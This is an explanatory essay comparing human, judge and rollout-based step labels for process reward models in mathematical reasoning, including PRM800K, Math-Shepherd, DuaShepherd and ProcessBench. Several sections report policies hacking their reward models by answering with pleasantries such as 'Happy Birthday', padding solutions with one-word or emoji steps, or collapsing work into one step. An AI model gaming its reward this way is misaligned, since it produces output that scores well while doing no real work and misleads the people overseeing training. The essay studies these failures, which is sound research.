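In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a reward model built on PRM800K. At its best, a policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, about the same as the 48.3% for one trained on checked answers. But whenever the reward model was the only source of reward, the policy eventually hacked it. Some policies ended up answering mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The usual method credits each solution step with the sum of all later rewards. With this method, training collapsed at around step 25, and the policy learned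 to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Crediting each solution step with the lowest later reward postponed the hacking to step 270 of training.

Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for the pleasantry can't reflect that nothing will follow. OpenAI's rules may have contributed, since they class empty encouragement as Okay and OpenAI counted Okay steps as acceptable. Any labeller would have rejected "Happy Birthday" as a complete solution, but nobody was reading the policy's new output. Human labels certify the steps that people have read, and training can lead a policy to produce steps unlike any of them. The remedy that worked was to check final answers on a tenth of the problems, so outcome supervision protected a reward built on human step labels.

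Human labels also did not make the reward model more reliable in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which compared two models trained on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. The two were equally good at choosing among eight candidate solutions. When each was used as the sole reward for one 7-billion-parameter policy, training collapsed within 50 steps with the model trained on human labels, but continued to the end with the other and showed no sign of reward hacking.

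### The large reward model as a labeller

OpenAI's main comparison between process and outcome supervision was unfair because the two reward models had different training data. OpenAI trained the PRM on solutions chosen for being deceptive, and the ORM on a random set about ten times as large. A fair test needed both kinds of label on the same solutions, which would have required far more human labeling than OpenAI could pay for. OpenAI therefore used the large PRM instead of people to label training data for smaller models, which had been pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

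A step counted as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. OpenAI chose this low threshold because the model was slightly biased towards favourable labels. As in the human task, labelling stopped at the first incorrect step. Each small reward model was then trained with one of three kinds of supervision. The table shows how each kind would label three solutions if the large PRM made no mistakes.

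| Solution | Step labels from the large PRM | Single verdict from the large PRM | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | all correct | correct | correct |
| Bad second step, right answer | correct, incorrect, then stop | incorrect | correct |
| Bad third step, wrong answer | correct, correct, incorrect, then stop | incorrect | incorrect |

OpenAI trained small reward models on step labels from a large process reward model (PRM), on the large PRM's single verdict for each solution, or on answer checks. The single verdict was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step. Each small model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results for every amount of training data, and single verdicts were noticeably better than answer checks.

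The second row of the table shows why the verdicts beat the answer checks. An answer check labels the flawed solution as correct, just as it would a sound one, so the small model is trained on a positive example that contains a bad step. The large PRM removes many of these examples. On MATH, wrong steps evidently led to right answers often enough to matter, although DeepMind had argued that this seldom happens in mathematics. The result also suggests that the large PRM could recognise bad reasoning behind right answers, even though its human labellers had seen few such cases.

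Lightman and colleagues call the large PRM's verdict outcome supervision. They consider it the more relevant baseline because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, though they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. The name is misleading because the verdict depends on every step, which makes it a process judgement that doesn't locate the mistake. Comparing it with the step labels shows the value of locating a mistake, while comparing it with the answer checks shows the value of reading the reasoning at all. Some of the gain over answer checks may also come from transferring the large model's knowledge of mathematics to a small one, which an answer check can't do.

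*Let's Verify Step by Step* found no simple way to automate process supervision, but it did automate it with the help of 800,000 human labels. The large PRM's output is an early judge label. In one respect it is cleaner than the human labels used to train the model, because the model scores each step from the problem and the steps so far, without seeing the correct answer. But the model learned to imitate people who had seen the answer, so it may have picked up any habits they formed from seeing it.

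Labels from the large PRM weaken human endorsement more. One of the steps it wrongly accepted comes from a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from after Alice's move. The probability is therefore 1/3, not 1/6. If the large PRM labelled that solution for a small model, the small model would learn that the step is correct, although no person had endorsed it.

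OpenAI concluded that a large reward model can "reliably approximate human supervision" for smaller ones. Its evidence was that the small models picked more right answers, which tests whether the large model's labels are useful. OpenAI did not compare those labels with human labels step by step, so it did not show that people would have accepted the same steps.

### Who did the endorsing

The labellers were contractors from Scale, a company that supplies data labellers to AI developers. They applied rules that OpenAI had written, and they kept the work only if their labels matched those of its researchers. So when OpenAI calls the reasoning that process supervision encourages "endorsed by humans", the endorsement is largely OpenAI's own.

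In mathematics this does little harm. Whether 2⁵ × 10⁴ equals 200,000 doesn't depend on who checks it, so a competent contractor's label is good evidence about the step. On harder material, the annotators' competence limits how reliable the labels are. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions to physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first to go wrong. The problems in MATH are much easier, so PRM800K's labels are probably more consistent, but they record the location of the first error, which is the part of the judgement on which people agree least.

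The 30-second rule both helps and hinders oversight. It rewards models for writing steps people can follow, which is what advocates of process supervision wanted. But it also means a step has to look right to someone reading fairly quickly, and the claim about five ways to swap the balls looks right. A specialist might catch that error, and might accept a harder step that a contractor has to reject under the rule.

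Who endorses a step matters more for the tasks Ought had in mind, such as business and policy decisions, than it does for math. A contractor can check whether a step in an argument for closing a factory is clear and consistent with the figures. But whether the step gives enough weight to the factory's workers is a value judgment, and the workers might judge it differently from the developer who wrote the labelling rules. PRM800K contains no evidence on such cases because the answers to MATH problems don't affect anyone.

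PRM800K is easier to audit than most commercial datasets. OpenAI published the labels and the instructions, and each record includes an anonymous code for the labeller and the time spent. The instructions asked labellers to assess machine-written explanations of each error and to write their own if none was right, but the published format has no field for explanations. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) therefore had to use another language model to classify the mistake in each rejected step.

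## Math-Shepherd: labelling a step by whether its continuations reach the answer

Later in 2023, researchers at DeepSeek and several universities published Math-Shepherd, a method that labels reasoning steps without using any human step labels. It counts a step as good if a language model continuing from that step can reach the known answer. Reward models trained on these labels usually picked more right answers than outcome reward models did. But the labels estimate the chance of reaching a right answer, as outcome reward models do, so the method brings back most of the worries that led people to propose process supervision.

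### The labelling procedure

Wang and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times and counting the wins. They judge a step by its "potential to deduce the correct answer" because they see reasoning as "a cognitive procedure aiding humans or intelligent agents in reaching a well-founded outcome".

1. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each write 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and the researchers remove duplicates.
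2. At each step of each solution, a completer with 7 billion parameters writes eight continuations, all the way to an answer.
3. A program compares those answers with the known one.
4. The program turns the matches into a label for the step, and a PRM learns to predict the labels.

The last stage can produce two kinds of label. If the *N* continuations end in the answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the known answer is *a*\*, the labels are:

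- hard label: 1 if at least one continuation reaches *a*\*, otherwise 0
- soft label: (number of continuations that reach *a*\*) / *N*

Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained their PRM on hard labels for convenience, since an ordinary language model can learn to predict one of two tokens. The tokens stood for "has potential" and "no potential", which describe the labels better than "correct" and "incorrect" would.

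When a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a right answer for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, against 92.6% and 45.3% for an ORM. Using the PRM's step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when the ORM supplied the reward. On MATH, the PRM also chose solutions better than a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. That comparison is weak evidence about the quality of human labels, because OpenAI's labellers had read solutions by GPT-4 while the test used much weaker models, and Wang and colleagues had about four times as much data.

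All of these figures count right answers, and an example in the paper suggests that they can include solutions with false steps. On a Hungarian exam question about an arithmetic sequence that begins with 18, the PRM preferred a solution that ends with the right 13th term, −18, while the ORM preferred one that ends with −8. But the second step of the PRM's choice gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference, and the correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. Unless the paper misprints the step, the PRM gave a false equation a score of 0.85.

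### Agreement with human labels

Wang and colleagues checked the method by labelling 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way because the sample was small. The completer used in this check was also much larger than the one that produced the training data.

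Hard labels agreed less with human labels when the completer wrote more than four continuations. A hard label needs only one success, so each extra continuation gives a flawed step another chance to be marked correct by luck. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more continuations. PRMs trained on hard and soft labels chose solutions about equally well, so a developer who looked only at answer accuracy would not have noticed the extra false positives.

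Agreement is much lower on competition problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completers, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of 61.0% to 66.5%. The largest completer agreed less with the human labels than the smallest did, though the small ones specialised in mathematics.

The paper describes two kinds of error. The completer may fail after a sound step, or it may correct an earlier mistake, which then gets a positive label. A stronger completer should fail less often after sound steps but also repair more flawed ones, so scaling it up may only replace one kind of error with the other. The paper uses another language model to find and discard successful continuations that explicitly correct the step in question. This raised agreement to 71.0% at best, but it made the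 labels depend partly on a second model's assessment of the text.

### What the reward model learns

Let *V* be the value of a partial solution under the completer. Each continuation succeeds with probability *V*, so if *K* of the *N* continuations succeed, the expected soft label is:

E[*K*/*N*] = *NV*/*N* = *V*

A PRM trained with the usual loss minimizes it by predicting the average label for each partial solution, which is *V*. The soft label is therefore an unbiased but noisy measurement of value, with variance *V*(1 − *V*)/*N*. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) accounts for this noise by treating the label as a count of successes. A second batch of eight continuations could easily give a different count, so a model that matches the first count exactly may be fitting sampling error.

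An ORM trained at every step has the same target. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove this for a model trained with squared error. Suppose 100 sampled solutions begin with the same two steps, and 30 end in the right answer. The ORM is trained on that opening 100 times, with the label 1 in 30 cases and 0 in the other 70, so predicting 0.30 minimises its squared error. This is the value of the opening under the model that generated the solutions. If the same model is the completer, soft labels for that opening will also average 0.30.

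The two methods differ in how noisy their labels are. Long openings rarely occur twice, so an ORM usually has to generalise from one ending for each, while rollouts supply eight new ones. An ORM label is in effect a rollout label with *N* = 1, and with unlimited data both methods would reward the same steps.

Math-Shepherd departs from this ideal in two ways. Its completer was not the model that wrote the solutions, so its PRM and an ORM trained on those solutions would estimate values under different models. It also used hard labels, for which the probability of a positive label is:

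P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − *V*)^*N*

This is still a kind of value, namely the success rate of a completer that gets *N* attempts and a perfect answer checker. Neither departure makes the label depend on whether the step is true.

Researchers nonetheless call both kinds of model a process reward model (PRM). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes in a footnote that some papers define a PRM as a model that judges whether steps are correct, while others define it as one that behaves like a value function.

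### A recoverable error and a hard but sound step

Suppose one solution to a problem contains a false step from which the completer still reaches the correct answer 20% of the time. Another solution contains a sound step on a difficult route, from which the completer succeeds only 5% of the time. With *N* = 8, the chance that every continuation fails is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, for the false step and 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, for the sound one. The false step therefore gets a positive hard label about 83% of the time, and the sound step about 34%.

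| Continuations | False step, 20% recovery | Sound step, 5% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 83% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | over 99% | 96% |

Sampling more continuations makes the sound step more likely to get a positive label, but it also makes a positive label for the false step almost certain. Soft labels avoid this inflation, but on average they are still higher for the false step (0.20) than for the sound one (0.05).

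*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models positive hard labels in the same way. It sets a threshold for a step's true success rate and calls a positive label "pseudo-positive" if the rate is below it. If the threshold is one half and all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a positive label based on one success in eight continuations has a 98% chance of being pseudo-positive, and one based on seven successes has a 2% chance. Discarding positive labels with few successes would therefore remove many pseudo-positive ones. It would not remove the label of a false step from which the completer recovers 90% of the time, because the paper's test of a label's reliability, like the label itself, is based on how often continuations succeed.

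Researchers use "label noise" both for errors in estimating how often a step's continuations reach the answer and for cases where that rate doesn't reflect whether the step is sound. Sampling more continuations reduces only the estimation errors.

### Three ways to turn values into rewards

The effect of these scores on a policy depends on how training uses them. One option is to pay each step for the change in value it makes. Take a problem that the completer solves half the time. The policy writes a useful first step, which raises the value to 0.7, and then a false one, which lowers it to 0.2. It then recovers and gives the right answer, so the value ends at 1. The rewards are +0.2, −0.5 and +0.8, for a total of 0.5. A solution with three sound steps might pass through 0.6 and 0.8 on its way to 1, earning +0.1, +0.2 and +0.2, which is also 0.5. The totals match because the intermediate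 values cancel:

(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁) = *V*ₜ − *V*₀

*V*₀ is the value of the problem before any steps, which the policy can't affect, and *V*ₜ is the value of the finished solution, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that maximises the total therefore maximises right answers. The false step lowers the total by 0.5, but recovering from it adds the 0.5 back.

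This is a case of *potential-based shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards to a task to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the designer can choose any function of the situation, called a potential, and add its change from one situation to the next to the reward without altering which policy is best. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Potential-based shaping can give earlier feedback on whether a policy is on course, but by the same theorem it cannot make the policy choose sound steps over unsound ones that succeed equally often.

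The cancellation holds only if training counts all later rewards equally and the finished solution's value comes from the answer check. If a learned PRM also scores the finished solution, the policy can gain by producing one that the PRM scores too highly.

In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) derive the same quantity from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a shared payoff fairly. They treat the steps as players and the final reward as the payoff. If the steps must stay in the order the policy wrote them, each step's fair share is the change in value it produces.

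In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) built a training method on changes in value. They state that step rewards should "indirectly maximize" the correctness of final answers. They also note that if the values describe the policy's own chance of success, adding the changes gives the same update as outcome reward alone. They therefore measure progress with a different model, called a *prover*. Each step's bonus includes only the change made by that step, not later ones, so the terms don't cancel.

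The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very capable prover succeeds from almost any step, even one that only restates the question, and a very weak one almost always fails, so in both cases the success rate barely changes from one step to the next. A prover weaker than the policy can still work if it succeeds after some of the policy's steps and fails after others.

A second way to use values is to reward each step with its full value and add up the rewards. Values are never negative, so longer solutions get more reward. Four steps valued at 0.9 each total 3.6, and forty such steps total 36, even if most of them contribute nothing. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for right answers plus the scores of a PRM built by Math-Shepherd's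 method. The model learned to exploit the sum by writing long runs of short steps such as "Understand pattern", and later steps that consisted of a single word or an emoji. The emoji scored only 0.20 and the word "nothing" 0.13, but the total reached 146 for one solution. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on right answers alone.

Gao and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the difference between adjacent scores, or by capping each step's reward at zero. Either way, padding no longer raises the total reward without limit. The problem came more from how the rewards were calculated than from the labels. When Cheng and colleagues trained policies with a PRM based on human labels, one method of subtracting the average reward penalised solutions with many steps, and the policy learned to put everything into a single very long step. Wang and colleagues had also given a reward after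 every step, and their policies improved, so padding isn't inevitable, though their training may have stopped before the policies discovered it.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that the problem is not limited to one model or training run. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a task in which the policy that maximises summed values earns a total reward at least 1/3 lower than the best policy's, on a scale where the best total reward is at most 1. They also prove that the policy that maximises changes in value instead will maximise the original outcome, whichever model supplies the values.

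A third option, which DeepMind used in PRM-RL, is to train the policy to imitate whichever of several candidate next steps has the highest value. No step gets credit for what the policy writes afterwards, but with rollout labels the training still depends on outcomes, because the score is a prediction of the outcome. If the values are exact and describe the current policy, the best of several candidates is on average at least as likely to lead to a right answer as a step the policy would have picked alone, so repeating the choice at every step can raise the chance of a right answer but not lower it. Given the two steps in the worked example, the rule would choose the false one, valued at 0.20, over the sound one, valued at 0.05, and the policy would learn to write the false step.

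The guarantee weakens if another model supplied the values, because a step that helps the completer may not help the policy. The values can also mislead when candidates follow different openings. Setlur and colleagues describe a search in which a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 ranks above one that raises it by 0.20, only because the first step follows a more promising opening.

### The case for rewarding potential

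The strongest argument for still using rollout labels is credit assignment, because a drop in value from 0.7 to 0.2 can be traced to a particular line. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%, which had raised doubts about their usefulness. When they measured progress with a prover, their policies needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an ORM and ended more than 6% more accurate.

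Correctness alone can also be a poor guide to what a policy should write next. Bao and colleagues note that a successful solution may contain a decisive transformation, a harmless restatement and an irrelevant detour, which deserve different amounts of credit. The Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, is an extreme case. Almost any first move is correct arithmetic, and the difficulty is finding one that leads to 24. Yu and colleagues trained a model on final results to score partial attempts at the game. Using it to guide the search raised the success rate from 11% to 78.7%.

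Setlur and colleagues go further, arguing that a policy may need to write repetitive "and even incorrect steps" to discover the answer. Their claim about how models learn is reasonable, but they give up the idea that a step should earn reward because a person would accept it.

The defence can also rest on the link between sound steps and correct answers in mathematics, which helped DeepMind's ORMs favour sound steps in 2022. Bao and colleagues provide newer evidence of this link. They derived step labels from final answers alone, without rollouts or judges, partly by checking whether similar steps in other solutions tended to lead to correct answers. They tested the resulting PRM on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. Its average score, which combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, was 60.0, close to the 61.9 of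 OpenAI's GPT-4o. Final answers evidently contain much information about which steps are sound, at least when a method can combine it across many solutions.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a theoretical argument for using outcome feedback alone. Their method starts with a dataset that records only the total reward for each attempt. It fits a reward to every step so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals, then trains on them as if they were real step feedback. They prove that this increases the data needed by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, compared with using real step feedback. The usual analysis had suggested that the gap could be exponential.

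The proof assumes a fixed dataset that covers the situations a new policy will encounter and the steps it will take. This is a strong assumption for language-model data because, as the paper acknowledges, when the situation includes all the text so far, covering each step is hardly easier than covering whole solutions.

The theory defines process supervision as revealing the terms of a sum whose total is the outcome, and this definition matters more for the oversight argument than the data requirements do. The nonsensical line in the face-mask solution does not change the total, so the theory gives no reason to penalise it. The theorem compares two ways of learning to get right answers, but people who wanted process supervision for safety were asking for a different objective.

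### Correctness and potential as separate scores

Some researchers now treat correctness and potential as separate signals. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts correctness-based and value-based step rewards in different categories. In *DuaShepherd*, which offers the most direct comparison, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K to measure correctness and another on Math-Shepherd's labels to measure potential.

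The two PRMs were often about equally good at choosing solutions. When each picked from 64 attempts at each MATH problem by a version of Mistral-7B, both were right 47.2% of the time. The potential PRM did slightly better with a stronger model's solutions, at 82.0% against 80.8%, and the correctness PRM led by five points with a third model's. The results on ProcessBench were very different.

| ProcessBench problems | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Math-Shepherd labels |
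|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| MATH | 66.1 | 27.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.6 | 8.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.0 | 4.1 |
| Average | 57.5 | 25.3 |

Training on rollout labels taught the model to find errors on grade-school problems almost as well as training on human labels did, but it taught the model very little about finding them on olympiad problems. This is roughly what one would expect if a step's soundness closely matches whether its continuations reach the answer on easy problems but not on hard ones. Other explanations are possible, because Math-Shepherd's completer was small and would often have failed on hard problems regardless of the step it started from, and its labels covered only GSM8K and MATH. A developer who compared the two PRMs only by how often they picked right answers would have seen little sign of this difference in finding errors.

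Wu and colleagues then multiplied the two scores, so that a step needed both correctness and potential to score highly. This raised the ProcessBench average from 57.5 to 63.0. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81 across the Mistral solutions, which doesn't support Wu and colleagues' description of them as orthogonal, a suggestion Pan and colleagues repeat. The correlation was 0.71 among solutions with right answers and 0.39 among those with wrong ones, so much of the overall correlation comes from both scores separating solutions that succeed from those that fail. Some solutions with right answers had low correctness scores, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that false steps can still lead to the right result.

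### Rollout labels and the four claims

A program assigns rollout labels without anyone reading the steps, so a label can't show that a person endorsed the step. An informed reader might well agree with the label, especially in grade-school arithmetic. But when the completer corrects a false step and goes on to reach the right answer, the false step is rewarded because of that correction.

Math-Shepherd's step labels are not independent of outcomes, because each label is calculated from the outcomes of the step's continuations. The completer writes these continuations, so the label does not depend on what the policy wrote next. The policy could still gain by making the completer's job easier. If it had memorized the answer, it could state it in the first step, and every continuation that copied the answer would count in that step's favour without any reasoning.

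Rollout labels do better on auditability. Anyone with the completer and the answer key can repeat the sampling and check that, say, about three in eight continuations reach 12. That makes a rollout label easier to check in this respect than a label in PRM800K, whose published records give no reasons. But the count doesn't show what is right or wrong with the step, so an auditor still has to read the step to find out. Also, in most training runs the policy's reward comes from a PRM's prediction, which nobody can trace back to a particular set of continuations.

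The method needs an answer key, with answers that a program can compare. The Hungarian exam question asks students to show that the first 13 terms add up to zero and to calculate the 13th term. A rollout can check only the calculation. A trained PRM will also score proofs, or the thirty-year forecasts that interested Ought, but developers can't test those scores against rollouts because they can't count how many rollouts succeed.

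## The Qwen team's comparison of rollout, judge and human labels

The two reward models in *DuaShepherd* were about equally good at choosing solutions but differed widely in how well they found errors. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team reported the same pattern in a comparison that also covered judge labels. The reward model trained on rollout labels picked slightly more right answers than the others but was the worst at finding wrong steps.

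### Two automatic labellers and one human dataset

The Qwen team collected about 860,000 solutions to mathematics problems, written by its own models, and labelled them all in two ways. The rollout labels were hard labels, based on eight continuations per step by other Qwen models. The judge labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters. The team told it to check each paragraph of a solution in turn, recalculate where that helped, explain any error and stop at the first one.

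The judge's prompt contained the problem and the whole solution but no answer key. The judge's labels therefore didn't depend directly on the correct answer, but later steps could influence how it labeled earlier ones.

The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied 264,000 training samples after the team removed problems that also appeared in its tests. All the PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the rollout and judge labels covered the same problems and solutions, so those two kinds of label can be compared fairly directly. The human labels covered different solutions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

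### Finding the first wrong step

To test whether the PRMs could find the first wrong step in a solution, the team used *ProcessBench*, a benchmark some of its members had published a month earlier (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

In one case, the problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Its third step then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign on one side. A model gets credit only for identifying the third step as wrong, not for noticing that the final answer is wrong.

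Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors. Three of them read each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Like OpenAI's labellers, the annotators could consult the answers. They were given full reference solutions because without them even doctoral students hesitated over the hardest problems. Annotators could mark a step wrong for leaving out a necessary justification, even if everything in it was true.

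The score, called F1, combines two rates. Let *E* be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and *C* the share of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*)

A model that passes every solution has a *C* of 100% and an *E* of 0%, so its F1 is 0. A model that passes every sound solution and finds a fifth of the errors has an F1 of 33. The ordinary average of its two rates would be 60, which would make a very lenient model look better than it is.

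### The reversal

In the other test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. Each PRM then picked the solution whose step scores had the highest product.

| | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 860,000 | 860,000 | 264,000 |
| Right answers, best of 8 | 65.9% | 65.3% | 64.9% |
| ProcessBench F1, average | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |
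| GSM8K | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

The order of the three kinds of label reverses between the second row and the third, but the two rows don't deserve equal weight. In best-of-8, rollout labels beat human labels by one percentage point, mostly because of one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the PRM trained on rollout labels got about 13 more of the 272 problems right. The PRM trained on human labels was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench, and its best-of-8 average rises to 65.6% if it ranks solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product of their step scores. A majority vote among the eight answers beat all three PRMs, with 66.2%.

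The three kinds of label gave nearly the same results on the best-of-8 test, so those results don't show that rollout labels are clearly better for picking answers. On ProcessBench, the best and worst labels were 16 points apart. Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, where DeepMind had found that right answers and sound steps usually go together, but fell far behind on olympiad problems.

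### Why counting right answers hides the difference

One reason is that the PRMs could make little difference. Even a perfect selector would have scored only 74.7%, because for the other problems none of the eight solutions had the right answer.

The other reason is that best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures measure trace error under a fairly strict definition of a wrong step.

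A PRM can even score lower because it detects bad reasoning. Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through a false step, and another reaches a wrong answer through an error that is hard to detect. A PRM that detects the false step but misses the other error will choose the wrong answer, while a PRM that misses both may well choose the right answer and score higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM. In best-of-N selection, it picked a right answer 68.9% of the time, almost the same as the 69.3% for the team's best PRM of that size. Those results concealed a large difference on ProcessBench, where the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. The ORM's score is close to the 40.1 of the much smaller PRM trained on rollout labels, which fits the earlier argument that rollout labels and outcome labels estimate the same thing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond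 Human Supervision* now recommends reporting a step-level score alongside answer accuracy, because the two measure different properties.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the cases that matter most for the safety argument. Zhang and colleagues measured how often different PRMs identified the first wrong step in these solutions.

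The Qwen team trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Math-Shepherd's published rollout labels and another on PRM800K's human labels. The first caught 3.8% of the errors and the second 38.2%. These percentages are averages that give the four problem sets equal weight, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the cases. If every case counts equally, the model trained on rollout labels caught about 19 of the 521 errors, and the model trained on human labels caught about 174.

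The labels don't explain the whole difference. Math-Shepherd's original PRM, which started from a different model, caught 13.9%. But we should expect a low rate from rollout labels, which often accept a flawed step if the completer can still reach the right answer.

The PRM trained on human labels did better but still missed about two thirds of the errors, perhaps partly because OpenAI had mostly given its labellers solutions with wrong answers.

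### The process-to-outcome shift

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution each PRM gave its lowest score, because best-of-N selection depends largely on that score. In four published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. For an eight-step solution, chance would put it there about 12% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring answers.

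The researchers call this a *process-to-outcome shift* and attribute it to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N. That may be part of the cause, but labels based on final answers could have the same effect without any tuning. The value of a partial solution is uncertain until the answer appears, and then it becomes 0 or 1, so the last score should drop sharply when the answer is wrong.

The position of the lowest score is also a rough measure. If a score reflects whether everything so far is sound, it should tend to fall as a solution gets longer and has more chances to go wrong, even in a PRM that gives the answer no special weight. The measure gets some support from the Qwen team's final PRMs, which were much better at finding errors and put their lowest score on the last step far less often.

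Zhang and colleagues also ranked solutions by the last step's score alone. This makes sense for a PRM that estimates value, because its last estimate covers the whole solution, while multiplying the estimates counts much of the same information repeatedly. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels picked a right answer 65.4% of the time with the last score, 64.9% with the lowest and 64.3% with the product. The model trained on human labels did worst with the last score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a general pattern, but some results in their appendix don't fit it. Math-Shepherd's original PRM and two others built by similar methods gained nothing from using the last score alone. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, neither did the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

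Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme shift in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They tried to train a PRM from final answers by treating a solution as only as good as its worst step. The PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of a solution and the same score everywhere else. It could predict whether the answer was right from the finished solution, so training didn't require it to examine earlier steps.

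### A lenient judge

A model can have a low F1 score because it misses errors or because it rejects correct work. The two rates that make up the score show that the PRMs trained on automatic labels failed in different ways.

| | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: errors located | 62.3% | 44.0% | 53.1% |
| GSM8K: sound solutions passed | 91.2% | 99.0% | 95.3% |
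| OlympiadBench: errors located | 12.7% | 24.7% | 35.7% |
| OlympiadBench: sound solutions passed | 41.3% | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH: errors located | 12.1% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| Omni-MATH: sound solutions passed | 54.4% | 95.4% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on judge labels was lenient. It passed nearly every sound solution, but on the two hardest sets it located fewer than a quarter of the errors. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also lenient, though less so than the smaller PRM trained on its labels. When Zheng and colleagues had the judge check OlympiadBench solutions directly, it passed 92.6% of the sound ones and located 38.7% of the errors.

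The PRM trained on rollout labels made both kinds of mistake. On OlympiadBench it flagged an error in more than half of the error-free solutions. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation, based on a comparison of rollout labels with the human annotations in ProcessBench. The labels tended to put the first error too early on problems the completer rarely solved, because the completer failed even after correct steps, and often put it too late on problems the completer usually solved.

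During training, a lenient judge would seldom penalize a sound step, but it would reward many flawed ones, and the policy could learn to make the kinds of errors that the judge misses. Rewards from rollout labels would also discourage sound steps on hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues combined the rollout and judge labels by keeping only solutions for which the two agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The team used the same filter on a larger collection to build its final PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. In solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the smaller model located 53.9% of the errors and the larger one 58.1%, averaged over the four problem sets.

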